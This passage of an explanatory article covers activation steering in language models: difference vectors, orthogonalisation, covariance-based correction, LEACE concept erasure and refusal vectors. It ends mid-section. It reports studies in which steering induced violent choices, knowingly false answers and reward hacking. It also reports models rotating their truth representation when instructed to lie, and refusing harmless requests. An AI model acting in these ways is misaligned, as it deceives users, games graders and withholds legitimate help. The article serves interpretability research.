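# Difference-of-activations rotation: isolating behaviour directions in language models

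## Difference vectors and how one is rotated away from another

Difference-of-activations rotation is a descriptive name for a family of methods that try to isolate one behaviour inside a language model. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. Researchers average these activations over texts that show a behaviour, such as refusing a request, and subtract the average over texts that lack it to get a difference vector. Adding this vector to the activations of a running model usually makes the behaviour more common, and subtracting it usually has the opposite effect.

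A difference vector often captures a second behaviour (the confound) along with the one researchers want to isolate (the target). To separate them, researchers change the direction of either the vector or the activations it acts on, which is geometrically a rotation. No single published method is called "difference-of-activations rotation". The methods in this family have their own names, and the most common is orthogonalisation.

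### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer computes an update for every token position, partly from the vectors at earlier positions, and adds it to the vector already there. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) studied four models of seven or eight billion parameters, with 28 or 32 layers and 3,584 or 4,096 numbers at each position.

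An activation, in the narrow sense, is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position, and it has several thousand dimensions. The similarity of two such vectors is usually measured by their cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even 0.3 is far higher than chance would produce.

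The linear representation hypothesis is the common explanation for why arithmetic on these vectors affects the text a model produces. According to this hypothesis, many concepts correspond to directions in the residual stream, and the more strongly a concept is present, the larger the component along its direction. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* cites the success of adding vectors as evidence for the hypothesis, since nobody trained the models to work with such additions.

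### Computing a difference vector

That paper's method needs only two prompts. For example, it runs the model on "Love" and on "Hate", records the activations at a chosen layer, and subtracts one set from the other. A vector made from "weddings" and a blank space led GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, to talk about weddings in more than 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% without the vector. But a vector from a single pair is noisy because it contains every difference between the two prompts, including incidental ones.

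Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages over many pairs instead. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built these pairs from multiple-choice questions. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang; answer A is to consent and answer B is to decline. Each pair contains the same question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter, so the two prompts differ in a single token.

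The experimenter then runs the model on both prompts and records the activation at the position of the answer letter. By that position the model has processed the whole question, so the activation can reflect what the letter stands for as well as which letter it is. With h⁺ for the activation on the prompt that shows the behaviour, h⁻ for the one on its partner, and N pairs, the vector is

v = (1/N) · Σ (h⁺ − h⁻),

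which equals the mean activation with the behaviour minus the mean without it. Raj used between 204 pairs (for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction) and 900 (for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear).

Each layer yields its own vector, so researchers have to choose a layer. Panickssery and colleagues tried adding and subtracting the vector at every layer, and kept the layer with the largest effect on 50 held-out questions. The effect was largest at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion version. Researchers also have to choose a token position. Others take the last token before the model begins its answer, or average over all the tokens of a text, and these methods can give somewhat different vectors for the same behaviour.

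Panickssery and colleagues argue that pairing cancels confounds, because everything except the answer stays constant within a pair. But pairing doesn't cancel anything that changes together with the behaviour. The answer letter is the clearest example. Activations always differ between "A" and "B", so if the behaviour were always labelled A, a large component of the vector would represent only the difference between the letters. Randomising which letter labels the behaviour makes that component average out. Tone, length and topic can also change with the behaviour, and they are harder to randomise.

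### Adding the vector and removing a direction

The first use of a difference vector is addition. While the model runs, one replaces the activation x at the chosen layer by

x′ = x + αv,

where the number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the behaviour. In CAA this happens at every token position after the user's prompt. With the corrigibility vector at layer 13 of the 13-billion model, the average probability of the corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.83 at α = 1 and fell to 0.45 at α = −1. The sycophancy vector did much less: 0.63 without it, 0.60 with it added, 0.56 with it subtracted.

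The multiplier has to be chosen carefully, because large ones spoiled the text in Panickssery and colleagues' tests. Vectors for different behaviours also have different lengths, so Raj rescales them to a common length within each layer before comparing them. Another limit, described in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), is that adding a vector shifts an activation by the same amount however much of the behaviour the activation already contains.

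Removal does depend on what is there. Let v̂ be the vector divided by its own length. The dot product x·v̂ is the activation's component along it, and

x′ = x − (x·v̂)v̂

sets that component to zero. There is no strength to tune, which is one reason why *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image models, uses this operation as its main test. The same work notes that a single removal often fails to erase a concept completely. One remedy repeats the removal with new directions until a simple classifier can no longer find the concept, at the risk of damaging other concepts that correlate with it.

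### Three things that researchers rotate

*Vector rotation* changes the direction of the difference vector, usually to make it perpendicular to a confound. It requires only the averages already described, and the model's activations don't change until the rotated vector is applied to them. *Activation rotation* leaves the vector unchanged and rotates the activations within a chosen plane or subspace while the model runs. *Learned rotation* is a change of coordinates in which training finds a new set of perpendicular axes for the whole space, so that a concept occupies a few axes of its own. The experimenter then edits the activations only along those axes.

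### Why a difference vector is a mixture

In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) write each activation as the sum of some amount of the behaviour's direction, a constant offset that all the model's activations share, and noise. Averaging removes the noise but keeps the offset, which is large. They took the mean activation at layer 29 of GPT-2 XL for fantasy stories, for science fiction and for sports stories, and looked up which tokens each mean pointed to most strongly. All three lists began "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive". After they subtracted the mean over general training text, the fantasy vector pointed to "enchanted" and "mystical" and the sports vector to "victorious" and "triumph".

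Subtraction, then, cancels whatever the two averages have in common. ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, sets out the algebra. Suppose that the mean over sports stories is

sports + stories + centre,

and that the mean over stories of all kinds is

stories + centre.

The difference is "sports" alone. In the test on GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for this difference were "applause", "clinch" and "cheering", which are closer to sport in general than the centred vector's tokens. The choice of what to subtract can also introduce another feature. "Love" minus "Hate" is (love + centre) − (hate + centre) = love − hate, and unless hate is exactly the reverse of love, the result pushes towards one feature and away from another.

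The 2026 paper *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. The experimenters wrote 270 pairs of prompts. Each prompt contained a task and a sentence about who or what would grade the answer, which was a program in one prompt of each pair and a person in the other. They took activations at the last token before the model's reply and steered at layer 36. Steering towards grading by a program made the model more willing to take violent actions in test scenarios and to give answers it knew to be false.

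In the discussion under the post they split the vector in two. One part compares prompts that announce a human grader with the same prompts without any such sentence. The other does so for the automated grader. Write h and g for these two vectors, each as "with the sentence minus without it". Then

g − h = (program − no sentence) − (person − no sentence) = program − person,

which is the original vector, since the prompts without a sentence cancel. The two had similar lengths and a cosine of about 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. The experimenters suggest that the large common part stands for the presence of a grader, whoever it is. If the lengths are exactly equal, g − h is at a right angle to g + h, so the subtraction removes that common part entirely. A reader's test supports this reading: a vector for merely mentioning that grading will happen had a cosine of 0.000 with the post's vector.

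In the agent scenarios, the harm seems to come from the "program" end of the subtraction. Steering towards the human grader reduced misaligned behaviour with both the full vector and h alone. Steering towards the program with the full vector increased it, but steering away from the human grader with h alone did not. The pattern was less clear in a set of text adventure games.

The same reader noticed a confound that the subtraction had left in place. In the original prompts the program checked whether the answer was correct, and the person judged how good it was. Who graded and what counted as good had changed together. The reader wrote four versions of the grading sentence, crossing machine or human (M, H) with correctness or quality (C, Q), and computed two directions:

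evaluator = [(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)] / 2

criterion = [(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)] / 2

The evaluator and criterion directions add up to MC − HQ, a reconstruction of the original contrast. The post's vector had a cosine of 0.66 with the evaluator direction and 0.76 with the criterion direction. The vector that had looked like one for automated grading was therefore a roughly even mixture of the two, with slightly more of the criterion ("correct or incorrect") than the evaluator ("machine").

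### Orthogonalisation

To take one direction out of another, researchers mostly use orthogonalisation. Let v be the target's difference vector and u the confound's, scaled to length 1. Split v into a multiple of u and a remainder, v = cu + v′, and require the remainder to be at a right angle to u. Taking the dot product of both sides with u gives v·u = c, because u·u = 1 and v′·u = 0. Hence

v′ = v − (v·u)u.

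This is the formula for removing a direction from an activation, with the target's vector in the activation's place.

Geometrically it is a rotation followed by a shortening. Let φ be the angle between v and u, at most 90 degrees. The part along u has length |v| cos φ, so by Pythagoras the remainder has length |v| sin φ. It lies in the plane of v and u, on the side of v, at 90 degrees to u. The vector has therefore turned away from the confound by 90° − φ and kept a share sin φ of its length. At a cosine of 0.8 the turn is 53 degrees and the share 0.6; at a cosine of 0.1 the turn is under 6 degrees and the vector hardly shrinks. (For an angle above 90 degrees the dot product is negative, and the formula turns v towards u instead.)

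Orthogonalisation and plain subtraction give different results. If g and h have equal length and a cosine of 0.8, orthogonalising g against h yields g − 0.8h, while counterbalancing yields g − h. These two vectors are about 18 degrees apart. The first has no component along h, but the second has a small negative one, so adding it also moves activations slightly away from "a person will grade this".

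The shortening matters when comparing effects, because a vector with 60% of its former length pushes the activations less, and a smaller change in the confound may be due only to the shorter length. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) restores unit length after each orthogonalisation to keep the size of the intervention consistent. This rescaling multiplies v′, including any noise in it, by 1/sin φ, which becomes large when target and confound nearly coincide.

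With several confounds, one subtracts the vector's projection onto the subspace they span: v′ = (I − P)v, where I is the identity matrix and P projects onto that subspace. Subtracting the confounds one after another gives the same result only if they are already at right angles to each other. Confounds can also include things other than behaviours, such as ordinary language. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) averages activations over nine stories for each emotion, and these averages contain a good deal of ordinary language as well as the emotion. To remove it, the researchers run the model on 40 neutral stories, find the main directions along which those activations vary, keep enough of them to cover half the variance, and project these out of every emotion vector.

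The reader who had split the grader vector also orthogonalised the evaluator and criterion directions, each against the other, and steered with the resulting evaluator-only and criterion-only vectors. At a strength of 0.1, the rate of killing in an agent scenario was 0.56 with negative steering and 0.78 with positive steering along the criterion-only vector, but 0.72 in both cases along the evaluator-only vector. The evaluator-only vector had the larger effect on reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a grading rule. The reader's measure of it went from 12 to 23 with that vector and from 18 to 15 with the criterion-only one. At a strength of 0.3, a random vector of the same length changed the rates in the agent scenarios by more than 40 percentage points, so only the results at the weaker setting are much use for those scenarios.

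Personality scores in the same test show that a mixed vector can hide opposing effects. At a strength of +0.3, the original vector left Machiavellianism at 34, the same as in the unsteered model. The evaluator-only vector raised it to 44, and the criterion-only vector lowered it to 27. A random vector gave 31, so part of the drop may be noise, but someone who had tested only the original vector would have concluded that grading has nothing to do with the trait.

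If two vectors have cosine r and each is orthogonalised against the other's original, the resulting vectors have cosine −r. Each result is perpendicular to the other original vector, but the two results are no closer to perpendicular to each other than the originals were.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Whether orthogonalisation gives the right vector depends on how the confound got into the difference vector. A two-dimensional example shows why. Let the target have direction a = (1, 0) and the confound direction b = (0.6, 0.8), which are unit vectors with a cosine of 0.6. Activations vary between texts only through the target, which adds +a when present and −a when absent, and the confound, which adds +b when present and −b when absent.

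Suppose first that the data are balanced, with the confound equally common in texts with and without the target. The confound averages to zero in both groups, so the difference of means is 2a = (2, 0). The confound contributes nothing to this vector, even though a and b are far from perpendicular.

When the labels correlate at 0.5, the confound is present in 75% of the texts with the target and 25% of those without. It contributes an average of +0.5b to the first group and −0.5b to the second, so the difference vector becomes 2a + b = (2.6, 0.8). In general, a correlation of r gives 2a + 2rb.

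The vector's dot product with b is 2.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.2. Orthogonalising against b subtracts 2.2b, which is (1.32, 1.76), and leaves (1.28, −0.96). The angle φ was 36 degrees, so the vector has turned by 54 degrees and kept 59% of its length. The result is perpendicular to b, as intended, but it equals 2a − 1.2b rather than 2a, which is (2, 0).

| Difference vector | Coordinates | In terms of a and b | Dot product with b |
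|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | (2, 0) | 2a | 1.2 |
| Label correlation 0.5 | (2.6, 0.8) | 2a + b | 2.2 |
| The same, orthogonalised against b | (1.28, −0.96) | 2a − 1.2b | 0 |
| Label correlation 1 | (3.2, 1.6) | 2a + 2b | 3.2 |

The contaminated vector had one unit of b too many, and the corrected vector has 1.2 units too few. This result does not depend on the correlation in the labels, because orthogonalisation removes any added multiple of b. It also spoils the clean vector 2a from balanced data, turning it into 2a − 1.2b.

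Whether orthogonalisation has damaged or improved the vector depends on how the model's later layers use the activation. If they measure the confound by the activation's dot product with b, the last column of the table applies. The supposedly clean vector, 2a, then triggers the confound with a strength of 1.2, because a has a positive dot product with b, while the orthogonalised vector leaves the confound unchanged. But the later layers may treat a and b as separate coordinates. They would then measure the confound by a dot product with (0, 1.25), which gives 1 for b and 0 for a. By that measure, 2a contains no confound and the orthogonalised vector contains −1.2 of it. Steering with the orthogonalised vector would then suppress the confound, and an experimenter might mistake that for success.

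A difference vector shows where the activations of two groups of texts lie, but there is evidence that the next layers can compute a dot product with a different direction. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) compares vectors that detect a mathematical concept in a text with vectors that make a model write the concept's name. The detecting vectors did not produce the word. Removing the writing vectors lowered the rate at which the model wrote the word by 0.33 to 0.41 relative to a control, but these vectors were weak detectors. Within a single chain of reasoning, they predicted a mention 64 tokens ahead with a score of 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) likewise concludes that one cannot recover the steering direction from the detection direction, and *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*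 (2026) treats the detection and intervention directions as separate from the start. Projecting out b therefore relies on an assumption about the model, which can be checked by steering with the result and measuring the confound in both directions.

When the later layers do treat a and b as coordinates, the right correction at a correlation of 0.5 is to subtract exactly one b. One can find that amount by looking separately at the texts that contain the confound and the texts that lack it. In each group, texts with the target differ from texts without it by 2a. A correction based on the covariance of the activations also uses the examples in which the labels disagree.

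At a correlation of 1 there are no such examples, because every text has both behaviours or neither, and every activation is (1.6, 0.8) or its negative. The data fit a = (1, 0) with b = (0.6, 0.8), but they fit equally well with the two swapped, or with a = (1.6, 0.8) and no confound. No method, including rotation, can recover a from these data alone. The experimenter needs new texts in which one behaviour occurs without the other.

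### Three ways for two behaviours to be correlated

People often call behaviours "entangled" without distinguishing geometric overlap from label correlation. *Geometric overlap* means that the directions of two behaviours in the model are not perpendicular. *Label correlation* means that the behaviours tend to occur together in the texts used to compute the vectors. Directions can overlap even when the data is perfectly balanced, as a and b do in the example, and label correlation can contaminate a vector even when the true directions are perpendicular.

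Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced label correlation in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. For ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench, they built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of examples from a single topic. With the skewed set, the cosine between a mean-difference vector and the topic's direction reached 0.849. The vector's score, which combines concept expression, fluency and instruction following, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Projecting out the topic direction raised the score to 0.583. By the formula above, this projection rotated the vector by about 58 degrees.

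Xenos and colleagues' result shows no sign of the overcorrection in the worked example, probably because the concepts' true directions were nearly perpendicular to the topic direction. In that case, orthogonalisation returns the clean vector under either account of the later layers. The projection required topic labels. Their own method uses the covariances of the concept classes instead, and it reached 0.543.

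A high cosine between two difference vectors can result from overlap between the behaviours' true directions or from correlation between their labels, and the cosine alone is not enough to distinguish the two. For example, if the true directions a and b are perpendicular and equal in length, but both vectors are computed from the same texts with a label correlation of 0.5, the vectors are proportional to 2a + b and 2b + a, and their cosine is 0.8. Before attributing a high cosine to the model, one has to count how often the behaviours coincide in the data, or compute the vectors from texts in which they do not coincide.

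Two behaviours are *causally coupled* when producing one makes the model produce the other, whatever the angle between their vectors. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) created such couplings by training models on documents about invented characters. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from having human friends. After training on these documents, the models showed neither behaviour. When they were then trained only to explain science like a rubber duck, they began urging users to let their friendships lapse. Models that had not been trained on the documents did not do this after the same duck-style training. For one model, an instruction to adopt the duck style was enough to make 45% of its answers discourage human friendship.

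To measure causal coupling, one steers behaviour i and measures how much behaviour j changes from its level in the unsteered model. This change is the cross-effect of i on j. Raj computed the cross-effects and the cosines between the vectors for seven behaviours in four models, and found that the cosine predicts the cross-effect significantly but only modestly. A right angle between two vectors is thus weak evidence that steering one behaviour will not affect the other. Unlike cosines, cross-effects can also be asymmetric, since steering i may change j even when steering j does not change i.

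## True statements and negated statements: correcting for covariance

Negation confounded early attempts to build a lie detector from a difference vector between true and false statements. A classifier that worked on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", failed on statements containing the word "not".

### Why truth vectors failed on negated statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied this failure in *The Geometry of Truth*, using datasets in which little varies except truth. They used 1,496 statements about the locations of cities, 354 translations of Spanish words and 1,980 comparisons of numbers, along with negated versions of the city and translation sets. They ran these through LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and took the activation at the full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole statement.

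At layer 12 of the 13-billion-parameter model, the axis that separated true from false city statements was roughly perpendicular to the axis that separated their negations. A second feature that correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones would explain this. Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association". Beijing and China are closely associated, and "Beijing is in China" is true while "Beijing is not in China" is false. The log probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to a text followed the same pattern, correlating with truth at 0.85 for the city statements and at −0.63 for their negations.

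Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, expressed the idea as a formula. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then approximately

μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P,

where μ is the mean for the topic. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while t_P reverses under negation. They estimated both directions by least squares.

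By this formula, the difference vector is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements alone and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated statements alone. Averaging the two cancels t_P, just as crossing grader with criterion separated the two parts of the grading vector. The dot product of the two difference vectors is 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²), so they are perpendicular when t_G and t_P have the same length. A truth vector from affirmative statements then does no better than guessing on negated ones, and if t_P is longer than t_G, it gets most of them wrong.

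Bürger and colleagues tested this on six topics at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B and found the same two directions in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B. On a held-out topic, t_G was accurate for both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P was accurate for affirmative statements but wrong about nearly all negated ones. Their detector, which combines t_G with a direction for negation itself, reached 93.9% accuracy on unseen topics. Logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates to the labels, reached 94.5% on the same balanced data.

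The separate truth direction helped only with unfamiliar material. On statements joined by "and" or "or", the detector scored 75% and logistic regression 70%. The gap was widest in role-plays that gave LLaMA3-8B a reason to lie, such as playing an estate agent selling a house with termites. On 104 clear lies and truthful replies from these role-plays, the detector scored 95% and logistic regression 79%. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) also found evidence for a single flat boundary between true and false. But truth isn't confined to two directions. After Bürger and colleagues projected out t_G and t_P, a classifier could still separate true from false city statements, probably through features specific to that topic.

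### Multiplying by the inverse covariance

Including negated statements removes t_P from the difference vector, but other features still vary among the true statements and among the false ones. If the directions of these features overlap with the truth direction, they add noise to the detector's output. The correction uses the within-class covariance Σ, the matrix describing how activations scatter around their class mean.

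Suppose that one detects truth from the dot product of the activation with some direction w. If δ is the difference vector, the two class means lie w·δ apart on this scale, and the variance within each class is wᵀΣw. The best w has the smallest variance for a given separation. Fixing w·δ = 1 and minimising wᵀΣw with a Lagrange multiplier λ gives 2Σw = λδ, so

w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ.

This is linear discriminant analysis, which dates from 1936. Marks and Tegmark use the term "mass-mean probe" for a detector built on the difference vector, with or without Σ⁻¹. They apply the correction when the test statements come from the same distribution as the training statements, and leave it out for other datasets, whose covariance may differ. They also prove that, with unlimited data, logistic regression finds the corrected direction if both classes are Gaussian with equal covariance.

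With 1,496 statements and 4,096 dimensions, the estimated covariance Σ has no inverse. A common remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix before inverting. The resulting direction, (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, also appears in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* by Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026). They show that it matches the direction of the plain difference vector δ when δ is an eigenvector of Σ, that is, when scatter along δ is uncorrelated with scatter at right angles to it.

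Correcting for covariance could not have fixed a truth vector computed from affirmative statements alone. Among true affirmative statements τp is always +1, and among false ones it is always −1, so t_P adds nothing to the scatter within either class. Because τp is perfectly correlated with the truth label, only new texts can help.

The directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8) from the worked example show what the correction does to balanced data. Activations with the target are a + b or a − b, so all their scatter lies along b. With noise of variance s² in every direction, Σ = bbᵀ + s²I, and Σ⁻¹a is proportional to

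a − 0.6b / (1 + s²).

When the noise is large, the corrected vector stays close to a. As the noise shrinks, it approaches a − 0.6b = (0.64, −0.48), which points along (0.8, −0.6). Orthogonalising against b gives the same direction, but the covariance calculation needs no labels for the confound.

The corrected direction detects the target more accurately. An activation's dot product with the uncorrected direction, (1, 0), is 1.6 or 0.4 when the target is present and −0.4 or −1.6 when it is absent, depending on the confound. Its dot product with the corrected direction, (0.8, −0.6), is 0.8 when the target is present and −0.8 when it is absent, regardless of the confound. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, the uncorrected direction misclassifies about 8% of activations and the corrected one about 2%.

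### Reading directions and steering directions

The best vector to add is still a multiple of (1, 0) if the model's later layers treat a and b as separate coordinates. Adding 2a turns −a + b into a + b, and −a − b into a − b, so the target appears and the confound doesn't change.

Moving the reading from −0.8 to 0.8 with the corrected direction means adding 1.6 × (0.8, −0.6), which equals 2a − 1.2b. The same two activations become a − 0.2b and a − 2.2b. A detector finds the target in both, but the confound has also changed a great deal. A reading direction should be perpendicular to everything else that varies, but a steering direction should reproduce the change that the concept itself makes in the activation, which need not be perpendicular to anything.

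Marks and Tegmark compared the two kinds of direction in real models. Their prompts listed Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE and ended with an unlabelled one. They added a vector to the activations of that last statement, or subtracted it, and measured how far the model's answer shifted. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels a false statement TRUE as confidently as it does a true one, or the reverse. As in the example, they scaled each vector so that, according to its own probe, adding it turns the average false statement into the average true one.

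| Training statements | Vector | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

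The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the difference vector had a much larger effect in the 13-billion-parameter model. The contrast was weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model, where logistic regression was slightly better at turning true statements false. Adding the negations improved the difference vector in every column.

A poor detector can also steer well. Marks and Tegmark computed another difference vector by contrasting likely with unlikely final words in text with no factual content. It detected truth worse than chance on some datasets, but it shifted the 13-billion-parameter model's answers from false to true by 0.70. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so the vector may have worked by making the statement seem probable.

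Detection and steering are still related. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat and found that steering was more reliable when the two classes separated well along the difference vector. Good separation along another direction, such as Σ⁻¹δ, is weaker evidence that steering will be reliable, because steering adds the difference vector.

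### LEACE: erasing a concept with the covariance

Concept erasure uses both directions. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) aims to change activations so that no linear classifier can detect a concept, and proves that this happens exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. With two classes, the means differ by δ, so any linear map that sends δ to zero is enough. Removing the component along δ is one of many such maps.

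LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the mean squared distance. It first whitens the activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions without correlations. It then projects out the concept and undoes the whitening. For two classes, the three steps reduce to

x′ = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where μ is the overall mean. (Σ is now the covariance of all the activations together, but Σ⁻¹δ points the same way as before.) The reading direction Σ⁻¹δ determines how much to remove, and the removal itself is along the difference vector δ.

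In the example with little noise, LEACE turns a + b into b and a − b into −b, which removes the target and leaves the confound intact. Plain removal of the first coordinate turns a + b into (0, 0.8), which also removes part of b. It changes the activations more, by a mean square of 1.36 compared with 1 for LEACE. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that plain removal and LEACE are equivalent when the activations have zero mean and the identity matrix as their covariance. Language models don't satisfy this condition because their activations share a large constant offset.

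Belrose and colleagues measured the difference by erasing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, erasing it with LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. A similar method that does not adjust for correlations raised the loss to 3.24, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An experimenter using only the unadjusted method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

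The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear ones may still recover the concept from the same activations. LEACE can also remove too much when the concept has many components. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) constructs a case in which the concept has as many independent components as the activation has dimensions. Each feature's covariance with the concept is small, but the only linear map that meets the condition sends every activation to zero.

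### Contrastive Covariance Steering

Covariance can also clean a steering vector without turning it into a reading direction. Contrastive Covariance Steering, which Xenos and colleagues published in October 2026, starts from the target's mean activation minus the average of all the class means. For each class it computes a scatter matrix around that average, S for the target and S̄ for the mean over the other classes. It then forms

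A = S − rS̄,

where r sets how heavily to penalise variation in the other classes. The leading eigenvectors of A are directions in which the target's activations spread out and those of the other classes do not. The method projects the difference vector onto these eigenvectors, often 32 of them, and steers with the result. A projection can only take parts of the vector away, whereas Σ⁻¹ magnifies whatever lies in directions with little scatter, including noise.

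In the test with skewed topics, the resulting vector was almost perpendicular to the topic direction, with a cosine of 0.071. Xenos and colleagues compared the method with six others on three models and four benchmarks, and it scored highest in all 12 combinations. On AxBench, where scores range from 0 to 2, it scored 0.36 to 0.47 points (75 to 151%) higher than the plain mean difference. Most of the gain came from the projection, which added 0.28 to 0.36 points even without the change of centre. The 23 human raters preferred the method's answer to each competitor's in 58 to 67% of comparisons.

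These gains depend partly on tuning r and the number of eigenvectors separately for each concept. With one fixed setting, the method still beat every other steering method in 10 of the 12 combinations, but its AxBench scores fell by 0.14 to 0.19 points. Asking for the concept in the prompt did better than any steering method on AxBench, scoring about 1.0 compared with about 0.8.

The choice of other classes matters too. Five to ten extra concepts gave most of the benefit, and the score fell when the number rose from 20 to 50. Xenos and colleagues mention correlated concepts as a possible reason. If another class partly overlaps with the target, penalising its variation also removes some of the target.

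### What happens as dependence increases

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, examined such dependence in a simulation. Their method trains two neural networks: an encoder that turns an activation into a code from which even nonlinear classifiers should be unable to detect the concept, and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from the code and the concept's value. Giving the decoder a different value steers the activation. They prove that this works perfectly if the concept is independent of everything else in the activation.

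To test what happens without independence, they generated artificial activations from three random numbers and a concept with four possible values. A parameter α controls how much the concept depends on the first number, from not at all at α = 0 to completely at α = 1. They trained new networks at each of nine values of α.

Erasure worked throughout: a classifier trained on the code predicted the concept no better than chance. The two independent numbers remained almost fully recoverable. Information about the first number decreased as α rose, though most of it remained up to α = 0.5. This loss is unavoidable, because a code that kept the first number would also reveal the concept.

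Simai and colleagues generated the activations themselves, so they could check each steering result against the correct answer. The error rose from 0.011 to 0.206 as the dependence increased. A classifier still recognised the new concept value at every setting, so detection again made the steering look better than it was. When the concept nearly determines the first number, changing one while holding the other fixed produces a combination that rarely occurs in the training data, so the decoder has few examples to learn from.

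### Directions that change from layer to layer

All these corrections use the activations of one layer, but the model's directions can rotate between layers. Marks and Tegmark found that in early layers of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, the truth axes for city statements and their negations pointed in opposite directions, then became perpendicular and finally aligned in later layers. The formula above gives this sequence if the general truth direction, t_G, starts out shorter than t_P, the direction that reverses under negation, and later becomes longer.

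Instructions can also rotate the truth vector. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) computed one truth vector while a model followed an instruction to be honest and another while it followed an instruction to lie. The two vectors were nearly parallel once true and false statements had separated, became perpendicular in the middle layers, and were nearly opposite by the late layers. The pattern appeared in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models and held across many wordings of the instruction to lie. It also appeared when models agreed with a user's false opinion, and when they described an object's position from another person's viewpoint.

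To look for a cause, Yang and colleagues copied average activations from lying runs into honest runs, one attention head at a time. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. A few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the shift towards false answers. Copying more of these heads increased the rotation and the false answers together, which suggests a common cause but does not show that the rotation causes the false answers.

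An edit at one layer also changes the activations that later layers receive, so Belrose and colleagues fit LEACE one layer at a time, on activations that the earlier erasures have already altered. Fitting every layer on the unmodified model and applying all the erasures at once might leave the concept in place. The same care is necessary with steering vectors, because two vectors that are perpendicular at layer 12 may overlap at layer 20, and a truth vector from honest prompts may point the wrong way in the late layers of a model that is lying.

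## Refusal of harmful and of harmless requests: removing the overlap

Models trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuse some harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as "how do I kill a Python process?" (a process is a running program). Researchers want to remove this false refusal, also called over-refusal, while keeping true refusal of harmful requests. False refusal is therefore the target and true refusal is the confound. Both lead to the same kind of reply, so a vector for one easily contains some of the other. Covariance methods correct for unknown features, but researchers can label this confound, which makes orthogonalisation possible.

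### Two vectors from three sets of prompts

*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu et al., 2024) uses three sets of 128 prompts: harmful requests, harmless requests, and pseudo-harmful requests, which are harmless but sound dangerous. The true-refusal vector, r, is the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones. The false-refusal vector, w, is the mean on pseudo-harmful requests minus the same harmless mean.

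Wang and colleagues chose the layer and token position by removing each candidate vector from the model's activations and measuring how much refusals fell. They then orthogonalised w against r and removed the result, w′, from the activations. Orthogonalising shortens the vector, but this doesn't affect the removal, which depends only on the vector's direction.

They compared this with removing the plain vector w from Llama-2-7B-Chat, and measured how often the model complied with each kind of request:

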